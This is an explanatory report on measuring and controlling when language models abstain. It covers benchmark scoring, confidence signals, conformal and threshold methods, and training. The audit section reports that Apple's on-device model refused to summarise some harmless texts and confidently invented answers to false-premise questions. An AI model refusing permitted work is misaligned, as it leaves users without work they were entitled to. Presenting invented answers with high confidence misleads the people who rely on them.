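The net score is the scoring rule from the previous section with λ = 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. The prompt doesn't include this threshold, so a model that answers only when it is 90% sure follows the prompt just as well but scores lower.

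This hallucination rate estimates how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the correct one. It divides wrong answers by all replies that weren't correct, while the rate in the first table divides them by all questions.

The version in use since October 2026 has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, and added new ones, so scores aren't comparable with the original version's.

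As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). The gap between the two figures means it got about 12% of the questions wrong, and the other 9% were abstentions or partially correct replies. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, although it could be from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded.

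Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is at most 64, the third-best on the list, so it answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly. The table compares Fable 5.2 with two possible results for Gemini 4 Carbon that fit these figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Risk | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 9 |
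|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 60% right | 60% | 1.6% | 4% | 3% | 58 | 55 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 40% right | 40% | 2.4% | 4% | 6% | 38 | 33 | 18 |

(Risk here leaves out partially correct replies.)

One could call either Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon the most reliable model. Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and has the best balance of right and wrong answers when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. Gemini 4 Carbon almost always abstains or gives a partial answer when it can't give the right one. Fable 5.2 is the better choice for a trivia app, but Gemini 4 Carbon is better in both of the cases shown with a λ of 9, which might suit questions about medicines. The published figures don't show which model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.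 Testing that would require comparing the models at matched coverage, with Fable 5.2 withholding its least confident answers until it answered as few questions as Gemini 4 Carbon.

The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. The next version learns the answers to 30 of the 40 skipped questions, so it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, even though its risk falls from 17% to 11%.

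A model can also get a low rate by knowing very little and abstaining often. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the original version of the test, at 1%. A model that never answered would have a rate of 0%. The net score has a similar weakness when a test is very hard. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of the 36 models they tested. They suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for each error. Scores have since risen enough that 0 is no longer near the top.

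Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall ranking of models, but there it uses accuracy and the hallucination rate instead of the net score. Accuracy makes up 10% of the overall result and the hallucination rate 5%, so a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer can lose at most 5 points out of 100 for guessing.

### A test on medical questions

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise when a doctor who is missing a fact should ask for it before deciding. It used multiple-choice questions, 1,007 from the medical exam set MedQA and 1,000 on clinical reasoning from AMBOSS, a private collection.

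Each question had four versions. The first was the original, and the second added an option to abstain, in a random position among the answers. For the third, GPT-4.1-mini identified the fact that mattered most for the right answer and rewrote the question without it. The fourth left out that fact and included the option to abstain. A model that can detect when it lacks the information to answer should abstain much more often on the fourth version than on the second.

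GPT-4.1 never abstained on either version. When told to reason step by step, it got 82% of the AMBOSS questions right with all the facts and 65% with the key fact missing. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, abstained on 56% of the complete questions and 66% of the incomplete ones, a difference of only 10 points.

The small model's abstentions were somewhat better than random. Without the option to abstain, it got 46% of the complete questions right. When it could abstain, it answered 44% of them and got 57% of those right. Random abstention would have left its accuracy at 46%. Whether GPT-4.1 was wrong to keep answering depends on λ. On the incomplete questions, its score per 100 is about 31 when λ is 1 and about −38 when λ is 3.

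The researchers also measured each model's uncertainty with conformal prediction. This method uses some of the questions to work out how many answer options a tester must keep for the right one to be among them 90% of the time. A confident model needs only one or two. When GPT-4.1 answered AMBOSS questions directly, without reasoning first, the average rose from 2.7 options to 4.1 after the researchers removed the key fact. The model's probabilities reflected the missing information, although the model never abstained. A threshold on those probabilities might have caught some of the questions that lacked the key fact.

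Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering the option to abstain raises uncertainty far more than removing a fact does. Part of that increase occurs simply because the model has one more answer to spread its probability over. For GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the average on AMBOSS rose by one option, from 5.71 to 6.71. Some results for the GPT models are also identical to four digits for complete and incomplete questions, which suggests a copying error, so small differences between those models mean little.

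Human annotators checked 50 of the questions, using answers from the Qwen models. They judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of the 49 incomplete questions they labelled. The model abstained on 5 of those 38, or 13%. It also abstained on 2 of the other 11, so 5 of its 7 abstentions, or 71%, were appropriate.

The researchers take the 71% as a sign that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But 78% of the incomplete questions called for abstention, so a model that abstained on 7 of them at random would be expected to do slightly better. Seven abstentions are too few to show that the model was worse than chance, but they give no evidence that it was better. The 13% is firmer evidence of a problem, because even allowing for the small sample, the true figure is unlikely to be much above a quarter.

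The instructions may explain some of the reluctance to abstain. They told the model that one option was correct, asked it to "make your best effort and select the correct answer", and didn't mention a penalty for errors. The answer key for the incomplete questions also kept the original answer, so a lucky guess raised accuracy and an appropriate abstention lowered it.

### A short test protocol

A team can avoid most of these problems by running a fairly small test of whether its new system is more reliable than the old one.

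1. Fix λ before running anything, and state it in the prompt if the system is supposed to adapt to it. Choosing λ after seeing the results makes it possible to pick the winner.
2. Report the numbers of right, wrong and abstained questions separately. Readers can then calculate accuracy, risk, either hallucination rate and the score at their own λ. Partially correct replies, refusals on grounds of harm and technical faults need their own counts.
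3. Compare the systems at matched coverage, and include random abstention as a baseline. Set any threshold on one group of questions and test it on another.
4. Include questions that the system should answer as well as ones that it shouldn't, and report the two groups separately. A test made only of unanswerable questions gives full marks to a system that always abstains. AbstentionBench, a collection built around unanswerable questions, includes answerable ones for this reason. Pairs like those in the medical study, with and without a key fact, are especially useful if a person has checked that the fact was needed.
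5. Use enough questions for the claim. Showing with 95% confidence that risk is below 1% takes about 300 answers without a single error. At 5% coverage, that means 6,000 questions. Agents also need repeated runs of the same task.

In this invented example, a company tests its old and new support chatbots on 800 questions they should answer and 200 that have no answer, with λ set to 3.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
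|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 640 | 520 |
| Answerable: wrong | 120 | 40 |
| Answerable: abstained | 40 | 240 |
| Unanswerable: wrong | 150 | 40 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 50 | 160 |
| Score at λ = 3 | −170 | 280 |

The new chatbot looks far better, but it answers 600 questions and the old one answers 910. To compare them at the same volume, the company ranks the old chatbot's answers by confidence and keeps the top 600. If 525 of those are right and 75 are wrong, the old chatbot scores 300 and beats the new one. The company could then keep the old chatbot and add a confidence threshold.

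## Finding out how likely an answer is to be right

The support company in the last example could rank its old chatbot's answers only because it had a confidence score for each one. The several ways to get such a score differ in how much computation and access to the model they need, and those that need the least computation often fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Scores from a single answer

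The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which includes the question and the model's own full answer and requests a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Getting this stated confidence takes one short extra call, or none if the model gives the number with its answer. The method works with any model that returns text.

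Token probabilities add no cost at all, but the developer needs a model or service that reveals them. A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens would penalize long answers, so *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses the geometric mean:

score = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.71. A stricter version uses the lowest probability, 0.5, because one doubtful token, such as the year in a sentence, can make the whole answer wrong.

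The raw probabilities a language model gives its answers are often far too high. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) divided the raw scores behind GPT-4o's probabilities by 4.1 to bring the probabilities into line with its accuracy. For a choice between two options, that correction turns 99.9% into about 84%.

Token probabilities also depend on wording. "St Louis" and "Saint Louis" are the same answer, but the model splits its probability between them. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the point where they settled on an answer. In 16% to 47% of hallucinated answers, the different spellings of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 20%.

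*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes two more problems. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" produces those words with high probability, so an honest abstention looks the same as a confident factual answer. On questions about citations, the signal tended to indicate more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. A threshold that works for one subject may therefore need resetting for another.

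To compute P(True), the software shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the token probability of each reply. If the model assigns 0.6 to "true", 0.2 to "false" and the rest to other tokens, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. This takes one extra call that produces a single token. Small formatting details affect the result, so *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), which tests the method on models that read images, checks several ways of writing each reply and keeps the highest score.

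A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It takes almost no compute to run, but the developer needs access to the activations and a set of graded answers to train it. *Entropy Alone Is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found that adding a probe to an uncertainty score helped detect confident wrong answers in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The paper tested only questions with short answers.

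### Agreement among several answers

The signals that take the most compute come from asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens. In self-consistency, the score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If four of five samples agree, the score is 80%. This method needs only the model's text output, but five samples take about five times as much compute as one.

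Counting matching answers is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, and harder for sentences. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers with the same meaning. Suppose a model answers five times when asked which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics:

- "St Louis"
- "St Louis"
- "The Games were in St Louis"
- "Chicago"
- "Paris"

A second, smaller model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The three St Louis answers form one group, and Chicago and Paris form one each. *HalluScan* (2026) then calculates the entropy from each group's share of the samples, p:

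H = −Σ p log p = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 0.95

The entropy would be 0 if all five answers agreed and log 5, or 1.61, if they all differed. Dividing 0.95 by 1.61 gives an uncertainty of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the grouping, the longer sentence would count as a fourth distinct answer and the uncertainty would be 0.83. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a version that sums the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting them, which requires access to token probabilities.

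| Signal | Extra cost per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None, or one short call | Text |
| Token probabilities | None | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | One call for a single token | Token probabilities |
| Probe | Almost none, after training | Activations and graded answers |
| Self-consistency | Several more full answers | Text |
| Semantic entropy | The same, plus comparing meanings | Text, or token probabilities in one version |

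Using more model calls often gives a better signal of whether an answer is right. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on questions about tables. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 with one call, P(True) had 0.57 with two, and self-consistency had 0.75 with five.

But the extra samples helped very little when Yang and colleagues compared how well different signals predicted which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B could solve. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, self-consistency with five answers scored 0.78, and semantic entropy scored 0.75. The version of the model that they had trained to assess itself before answering scored highest, at 0.80.

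Earlier studies also disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities work better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one works better can change with how the two are compared, even when the answers are the same. A developer who can read token probabilities should therefore try them on the product's own questions before paying for five answers.

### An audit of Apple's on-device model

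Developers who build on someone else's model often can't see token probabilities. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, an audit from August 2026, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu examined what is possible without them. They tested the language model that Apple offers to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. Apple publishes results for specialized versions of the model, but outside developers can't use the private version that the audit discusses.

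On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47). About 68% of its answers were wrong but had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Stated confidence was just as uninformative in three other small models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3B, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. But those models were confidently wrong less often, with Llama at only 36%.

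The audit also included 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. Apple's model confidently invented answers to 69% of them and abstained on the rest, while the other models invented answers to 7% to 26%. Apple's model also refused to summarize 57 of 310 harmless texts (18%), while the others refused none, so general recklessness or caution doesn't fully explain the pattern. Apple's more permissive safety setting barely changed the refusal rate. When the model did write a summary, it was faithful to the text more often than the other models were.

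Users had little chance of spotting the errors themselves. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 features that a user can see, including length, hedging words and stated confidence. For Apple's model, it separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. The paper describes that model's errors as the hardest to detect of all the models tested, but the AUROC for Gemma was slightly lower, at 0.54.

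They then compared signals that an app developer could calculate:

| Signal | AUROC, trivia questions | AUROC, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging compared with checking in the written reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| The two combined | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

None of the four signals that take little compute worked well on both kinds of question. Apple's software doesn't reveal token probabilities or activations, so the audit couldn't test token probabilities, P(True) or a probe. Its result shows what an outside developer can do with a single answer, and Apple might be able to do better.

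Finally, Pandey and colleagues added software that drew five samples and abstained when they didn't agree enough, with the threshold set on separate questions. On 76 false-premise questions, confident inventions fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. On 103 factual questions, selective accuracy rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, and coverage fell to 28.2%. Those percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | One answer | Five samples, with abstention |
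|---|---|---|
| Right | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong | 59 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 74 |

By withholding answers, the software avoided 54 wrong ones but lost 20 right ones, which is worthwhile if λ is above 0.37. If λ is above 4.8, the remaining 5 errors outweigh the 24 right answers, and a system that never answers would score higher. Withholding answers at random would have left accuracy at about 43%, so the improvement isn't just a result of answering less. With only 29 answers given, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 92%.

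The false-premise result also looks less impressive than it first appears. The software abstained on 97% of the false-premise questions, but it also abstained on 72% of ordinary factual questions. Some of the drop in invented answers therefore came from a general tendency to abstain.

Checking for agreement requires four more answers to every question, which uses battery and makes the user wait. A device can generate the samples in parallel, so the wait may be less than five times as long. Five samples gave most of the available benefit, and an app could reserve them for questions where an error would be serious. Pandey and colleagues didn't record which version of Apple's model they tested, and a later update may behave differently. Checking for agreement can't help with the refused summaries, because it can only withhold answers that the model would otherwise give.

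### Second Guess

Five samples may be too many for a phone, but one test for multiple-choice questions needs only two. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asks a small model the same question twice, adding "I don't know" to the options the second time. The system keeps the answer if the model picks it both times and abstains otherwise.

The test used four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and 100 questions from each of four question sets. On average, wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 20.1% of all questions. The system also withheld right answers to 9.3% of the questions, slightly less than one right answer for every two errors it avoided.

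The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one set, Qwen3-4B switched only 2 of its wrong answers to that option but changed 21 to another answer, right or wrong. The extra option works mainly by disturbing the model's choice, and weakly supported answers tend to change.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report a larger benefit from Second Guess than from a threshold on token probabilities. Part of the difference is that Second Guess abstained on about 29% of questions and the threshold on only 13%. For each error avoided, the threshold lost about 0.55 right answers and Second Guess about 0.46, so on these averages Second Guess has a real but fairly small advantage. They didn't compare Second Guess with self-consistency.

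The test helps weak models most. Llama-3.1-8B got only about 32% of one difficult set right, and the test cut its combined share of wrong answers and withheld right answers on that set by more than 25 percentage points. Qwen3-4B got about 85% of a common-sense set right, and the test brought no improvement there. The models answered without reasoning first, and this form of the method only works on questions with fixed options.

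### Whether models act on their own confidence

All these methods use software outside the model to decide when to abstain. That would matter less if models could already predict their own errors well and responded accordingly.

Kumaran and colleagues tested this with 1,000 four-option questions based on SimpleQA. They had GPT-4o answer all of them and recorded its token probabilities to measure its confidence. They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain and a warning to be careful. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%, mostly where its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times as much influence on the decision as the difficulty of the question or the other factors they measured. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

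Researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing it directly in Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it while the model ran. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the option to abstain. This is good evidence that something like confidence drives the decision to abstain, at least in Gemma.

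But using confidence doesn't guarantee good decisions. The option to abstain raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Per 1,000 questions, it gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones, which is a net gain only if λ is above about 1.5. When the researchers told it to answer only above a stated confidence, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but it followed the threshold loosely. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time even when the threshold was 46%.

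In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For all four models in the study, stated confidence helped predict when the model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. But it was worse than token probabilities at predicting which answers were right.

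Across all the tests, stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no such gap. For the models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance. High stated confidence from these models is therefore better evidence that the model would stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

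Reasoning models had the same gap, but their token probabilities were less useful. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than those probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons, perhaps because a reasoning model has largely settled on an answer before writing it, and its uncertainty is spread through the reasoning instead.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the model had answered, before it was told that it could abstain. A probe could predict whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The later choice was therefore more or less settled by that point, on grounds only loosely related to whether the answer was correct.

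Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, are more hopeful that models can distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. They gave ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of both, including questions about a text with the needed passage missing. Before the model wrote anything, they compared the scores of its most likely first token for an answer and its most likely first token for an abstention. The difference separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

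They traced the decision to about 5% of each model's components. Those that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that push towards abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Greatly amplifying the first group almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but even amplifying the second group a thousandfold didn't stop the models from answering some unanswerable ones. A small classifier based on these components was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own first-token scores.

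Nguyen and colleagues therefore see hallucination as a failure to act on information the model has, while Kumaran's probes found little information about correctness. The findings may conflict because Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions, while all of Kumaran's had answers. A model can detect a missing passage or an impossible premise from the question itself, but a question about an obscure birthday looks the same whether or not the model has the right date.

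Their results on sampling also differ from the Apple audit's. Semantic entropy was close to useless in their tests, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.60 depending on the model, while disagreement among samples stopped nearly all of the Apple model's inventions. One reason may be that the audit reports results at a single, very cautious threshold, which would catch most false premises even with a mediocre signal. The type of question may also matter, because a model may invent a different detail each time it is asked about something imaginary but can misread a text the same way every time.

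### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement between its answers doesn't prove that they are right. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model's default reply and 15 random samples all mean the same thing. They tested how well different signals distinguished right answers from these errors and from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs for four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions.

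| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was among the best signals for errors that varied and the worst for errors that repeated, because 15 identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, just as 15 identical right ones do. Probes were the most robust signal, though they did worse on a question set they hadn't been trained on. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. As models improve, a growing share of their mistakes may therefore be repeated errors, which can't be caught by checking whether answers agree.

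*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often answers are wrong when a model's samples agree, using 265,000 samples from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate on the same questions but less consistent, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. An app that automatically trusted high agreement would therefore have done worse with the larger model.

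Taking more samples doesn't solve this. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers would appear if a model had a fixed preference for one wrong answer to each question and drew every sample independently. This accounted for 81% to 93% of GPT-4.1's agreement on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and for nearly all of it in five open models. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins a majority vote 68% of the time with 5 samples and about 93% of the time with 51, because the extra samples only measure the model's preference more precisely.

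A different model may not make the same error. When Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama3.1-70B also repeatedly gave that answer in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first one's answer, and trained a probe on the second model's activations as well as the first's. For Llama3.1-8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

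*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar benefit from text alone. It takes two samples from each of five models instead of ten from one model. The models come from different developers, and all have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method measures how much more the first model's answers differ from the other models' answers than from one another. This extra disagreement was most useful when the first model's own samples agreed, which is when self-consistency fails. It worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions.

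The number of samples stays at ten, but a phone would have to store five models or send the question elsewhere. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Ding found that some GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong options more often than they would by chance, so agreement between two companies' models does not prove that an answer is right.

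## Where to put the decision to abstain: prompt, threshold or training

A confidence score has no effect unless something acts on it. The operator (whoever runs the system) can describe the stakes in the prompt and let the model decide whether to abstain. Alternatively, separate software can withhold any answer that scores below a threshold, or a developer can train the model to abstain on its own. For a company's support chatbot, these options mean rewriting its instructions, adding a filter between it and the customer, or changing its parameters.

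| | Prompt | Threshold outside the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Text access | A confidence score and graded answers | Access to the parameters, training questions and hardware |
| Extra cost per question | A longer prompt | Almost nothing to several more answers | None |
| How to change coverage later | Rewrite the prompt and test it | Move the threshold | Train again |

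### Stating the stakes in the prompt

In the prompting method *I-CALM*, a factual question comes with a request for the model's confidence, a stated payoff for each outcome, and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4.

The test used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. Each cell gives coverage first and then risk.

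| Model | Plain question | Permission to say "I don't know" | I-CALM | Threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53.3% | 29%, 22.0% | 56%, 35.5% | 56%, 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100%, 44.4% | 70%, 32.5% | 71%, 32.2% | 71%, 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68.3% | 0.2%, 12.1% | 45%, 51.5% | 45%, 57.1% |

With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini gave about 32 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer right ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.3. Just telling the model it could say "I don't know" worked about as well as I-CALM on Gemini, but it made Llama stop answering almost entirely.

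Whether I-CALM beats a threshold on stated confidence is less clear. The paper scores each method by the share of errors it withholds minus the share of right answers it withholds, and reports an average improvement of 28.7%. That figure averages a 78% improvement for Llama, a 16% improvement for Gemini and an 8% decline for GPT-5 mini.

None of the models followed the payoffs closely. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer and a reward of 0.4 points for abstaining, the λ rule gives a confidence threshold of 70%. A model that followed the rule with accurate confidence would get more than 70% of its answers right, but GPT-5 mini got 64.5% right, Gemini 67.8% and Llama 48.5%.

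Increasing the penalty or the reward for abstaining didn't solve this. In a version of the prompt without the five principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have pushed GPT-5 mini's threshold above 99%, but its risk stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 should have stopped it answering altogether, because no answer could earn more than 1 point. Its risk fell to 28.5%, but it still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right.

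Changes in wording, however, had large effects. Removing the request to state its confidence lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 25%, while removing the payoffs raised it to 76%. An operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes but has to test each version, and test it again whenever the model changes.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold outside the model is easier to control. A simple way to choose one is to grade a sample of answers and pick the lowest confidence threshold at which the error rate is acceptable, though the sample may contain fewer errors than usual by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) accounts for this with confidence intervals. The method works even if the confidence score is badly calibrated, because it uses only how the score ranks the answers.

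1. Before looking at any results, choose the highest acceptable risk, α, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, δ, and K candidate thresholds.
2. Run the model on a set of questions kept aside for this purpose and grade its answers.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the answers above it, n, and the wrong ones among them, w.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold, with confidence 1 − δ/K.
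5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is no higher than α. If none qualifies, the data can't support the target.

Each extra candidate is another chance for a lucky result, which is why the fourth step divides δ by K. Dong and Shinnou offer two formulas for the bound. The simpler one, named after Hoeffding, is

w/n + √(ln(K/δ)/(2n))

The other, named after Clopper and Pearson, gives the highest true error rate at which a sample of n answers would have a δ/K chance of containing w or fewer errors. Calculating it requires a standard statistical function, but it is usually tighter when few answers are wrong.

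Suppose the support company grades 1,000 of its chatbot's answers. It wants a risk of at most 10% and accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Splitting that 5% evenly across five candidate thresholds allows a 1% chance of failure for each, so each bound needs 99% confidence.

| Confidence threshold | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
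| 50% | 800 | 120 | 15.0% | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| 60% | 700 | 77 | 11.0% | 16.7% | 14.1% |
| 70% | 600 | 48 | 8.0% | 14.2% | 11.0% |
| 80% | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 10.8% | 4.8% |

Based on the error rate alone, the company would choose a threshold of 70%. But the Clopper–Pearson bound at 70% is 11.0%, so the company has to choose 80%, where the chatbot answers half the questions. No threshold qualifies under the Hoeffding bound. If the company graded another 3,000 answers, for a total of 4,000, and found the same error rates, the Clopper–Pearson bound at 70% would fall to 9.4% and the chatbot could answer 60% of the questions.

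The guarantee covers the average over all the questions the chatbot answers, so the chatbot could still get 30% of refund questions wrong if it got nearly everything else right. The guarantee also depends on the grading. For one of their tests, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6. If the grading is lenient, the real error rate can be higher than the bound.

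The experiments covered seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy as the score and 100 random splits of the data. Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of a set of common-sense questions wrong when it answered all of them. With a 5% target and the Clopper–Pearson bound, its error rate averaged 4.4% and it answered 66% of the questions.

Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, got 34.7% wrong. The procedure found a qualifying threshold for it in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average risk in those 14 was 5.5%, above the target. When thresholds rarely qualify, the ones that do often qualify by luck. The experiments also omitted the division by K and treated every score in the data as a candidate, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. A company that needs the guarantee should keep the division by K.

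### When the questions change

The proof assumes that future questions come from the same source as the graded ones, and that the model and its settings stay fixed. Suppose the company launches a new product that its chatbot confuses with an old one. Many wrong answers about the new product might score above 80%. None of the 1,000 graded answers were about that product, so the 7.8% bound would no longer apply. Updating the model would also invalidate the bound.

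Terven and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-14B's confidence on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and showed only the answers rated above 65%. Of the answers shown, 23.0% were wrong on new TriviaQA questions and 63.2% were wrong on NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into Google. Strict grading explains part of the NQ-Open error rate, because a later check of 75 responses found 19 right answers that the grader had marked as wrong. The calibration carried no formal guarantee, and one obtained on TriviaQA would not have covered NQ-Open.

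The remedy is to regularly grade a fresh sample, including answers the filter withheld, and repeat the calibration. If the company grades only the answers customers saw, it can discover that the threshold is too low but not that it is too high.

### Training with labels and rewards

Training puts the decision in the model's parameters. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question and compared its answer with the answer key. They added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the two matched and "I am unsure" if they didn't, then trained the model on the results. A variant replaces the answers to questions the model got wrong with an expression of uncertainty, such as "I don't know".

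In most of the researchers' tests, this training made the model's confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On exam subjects left out of training, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4% on this kind of ranking, compared with 67.4% after ordinary training. LLaMA-7B's score fell from 78.1% to 74.6% on unfamiliar topics in another question set. The researchers concluded that declining to answer is a general skill that carries over to new tasks.

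A later test casts doubt on this. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on factual questions, using "I don't know" as the label for any question it failed in all 256 tries. They then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It abstained on 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, while the same model without this training got 83.0% right. Fixed labels can also go out of date, because they record what the model knew before training, and training changes that.

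TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' method, uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed labels. The model replies to each question several times, and a second model grades the replies. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Training then makes replies that score above the average for that question more likely.

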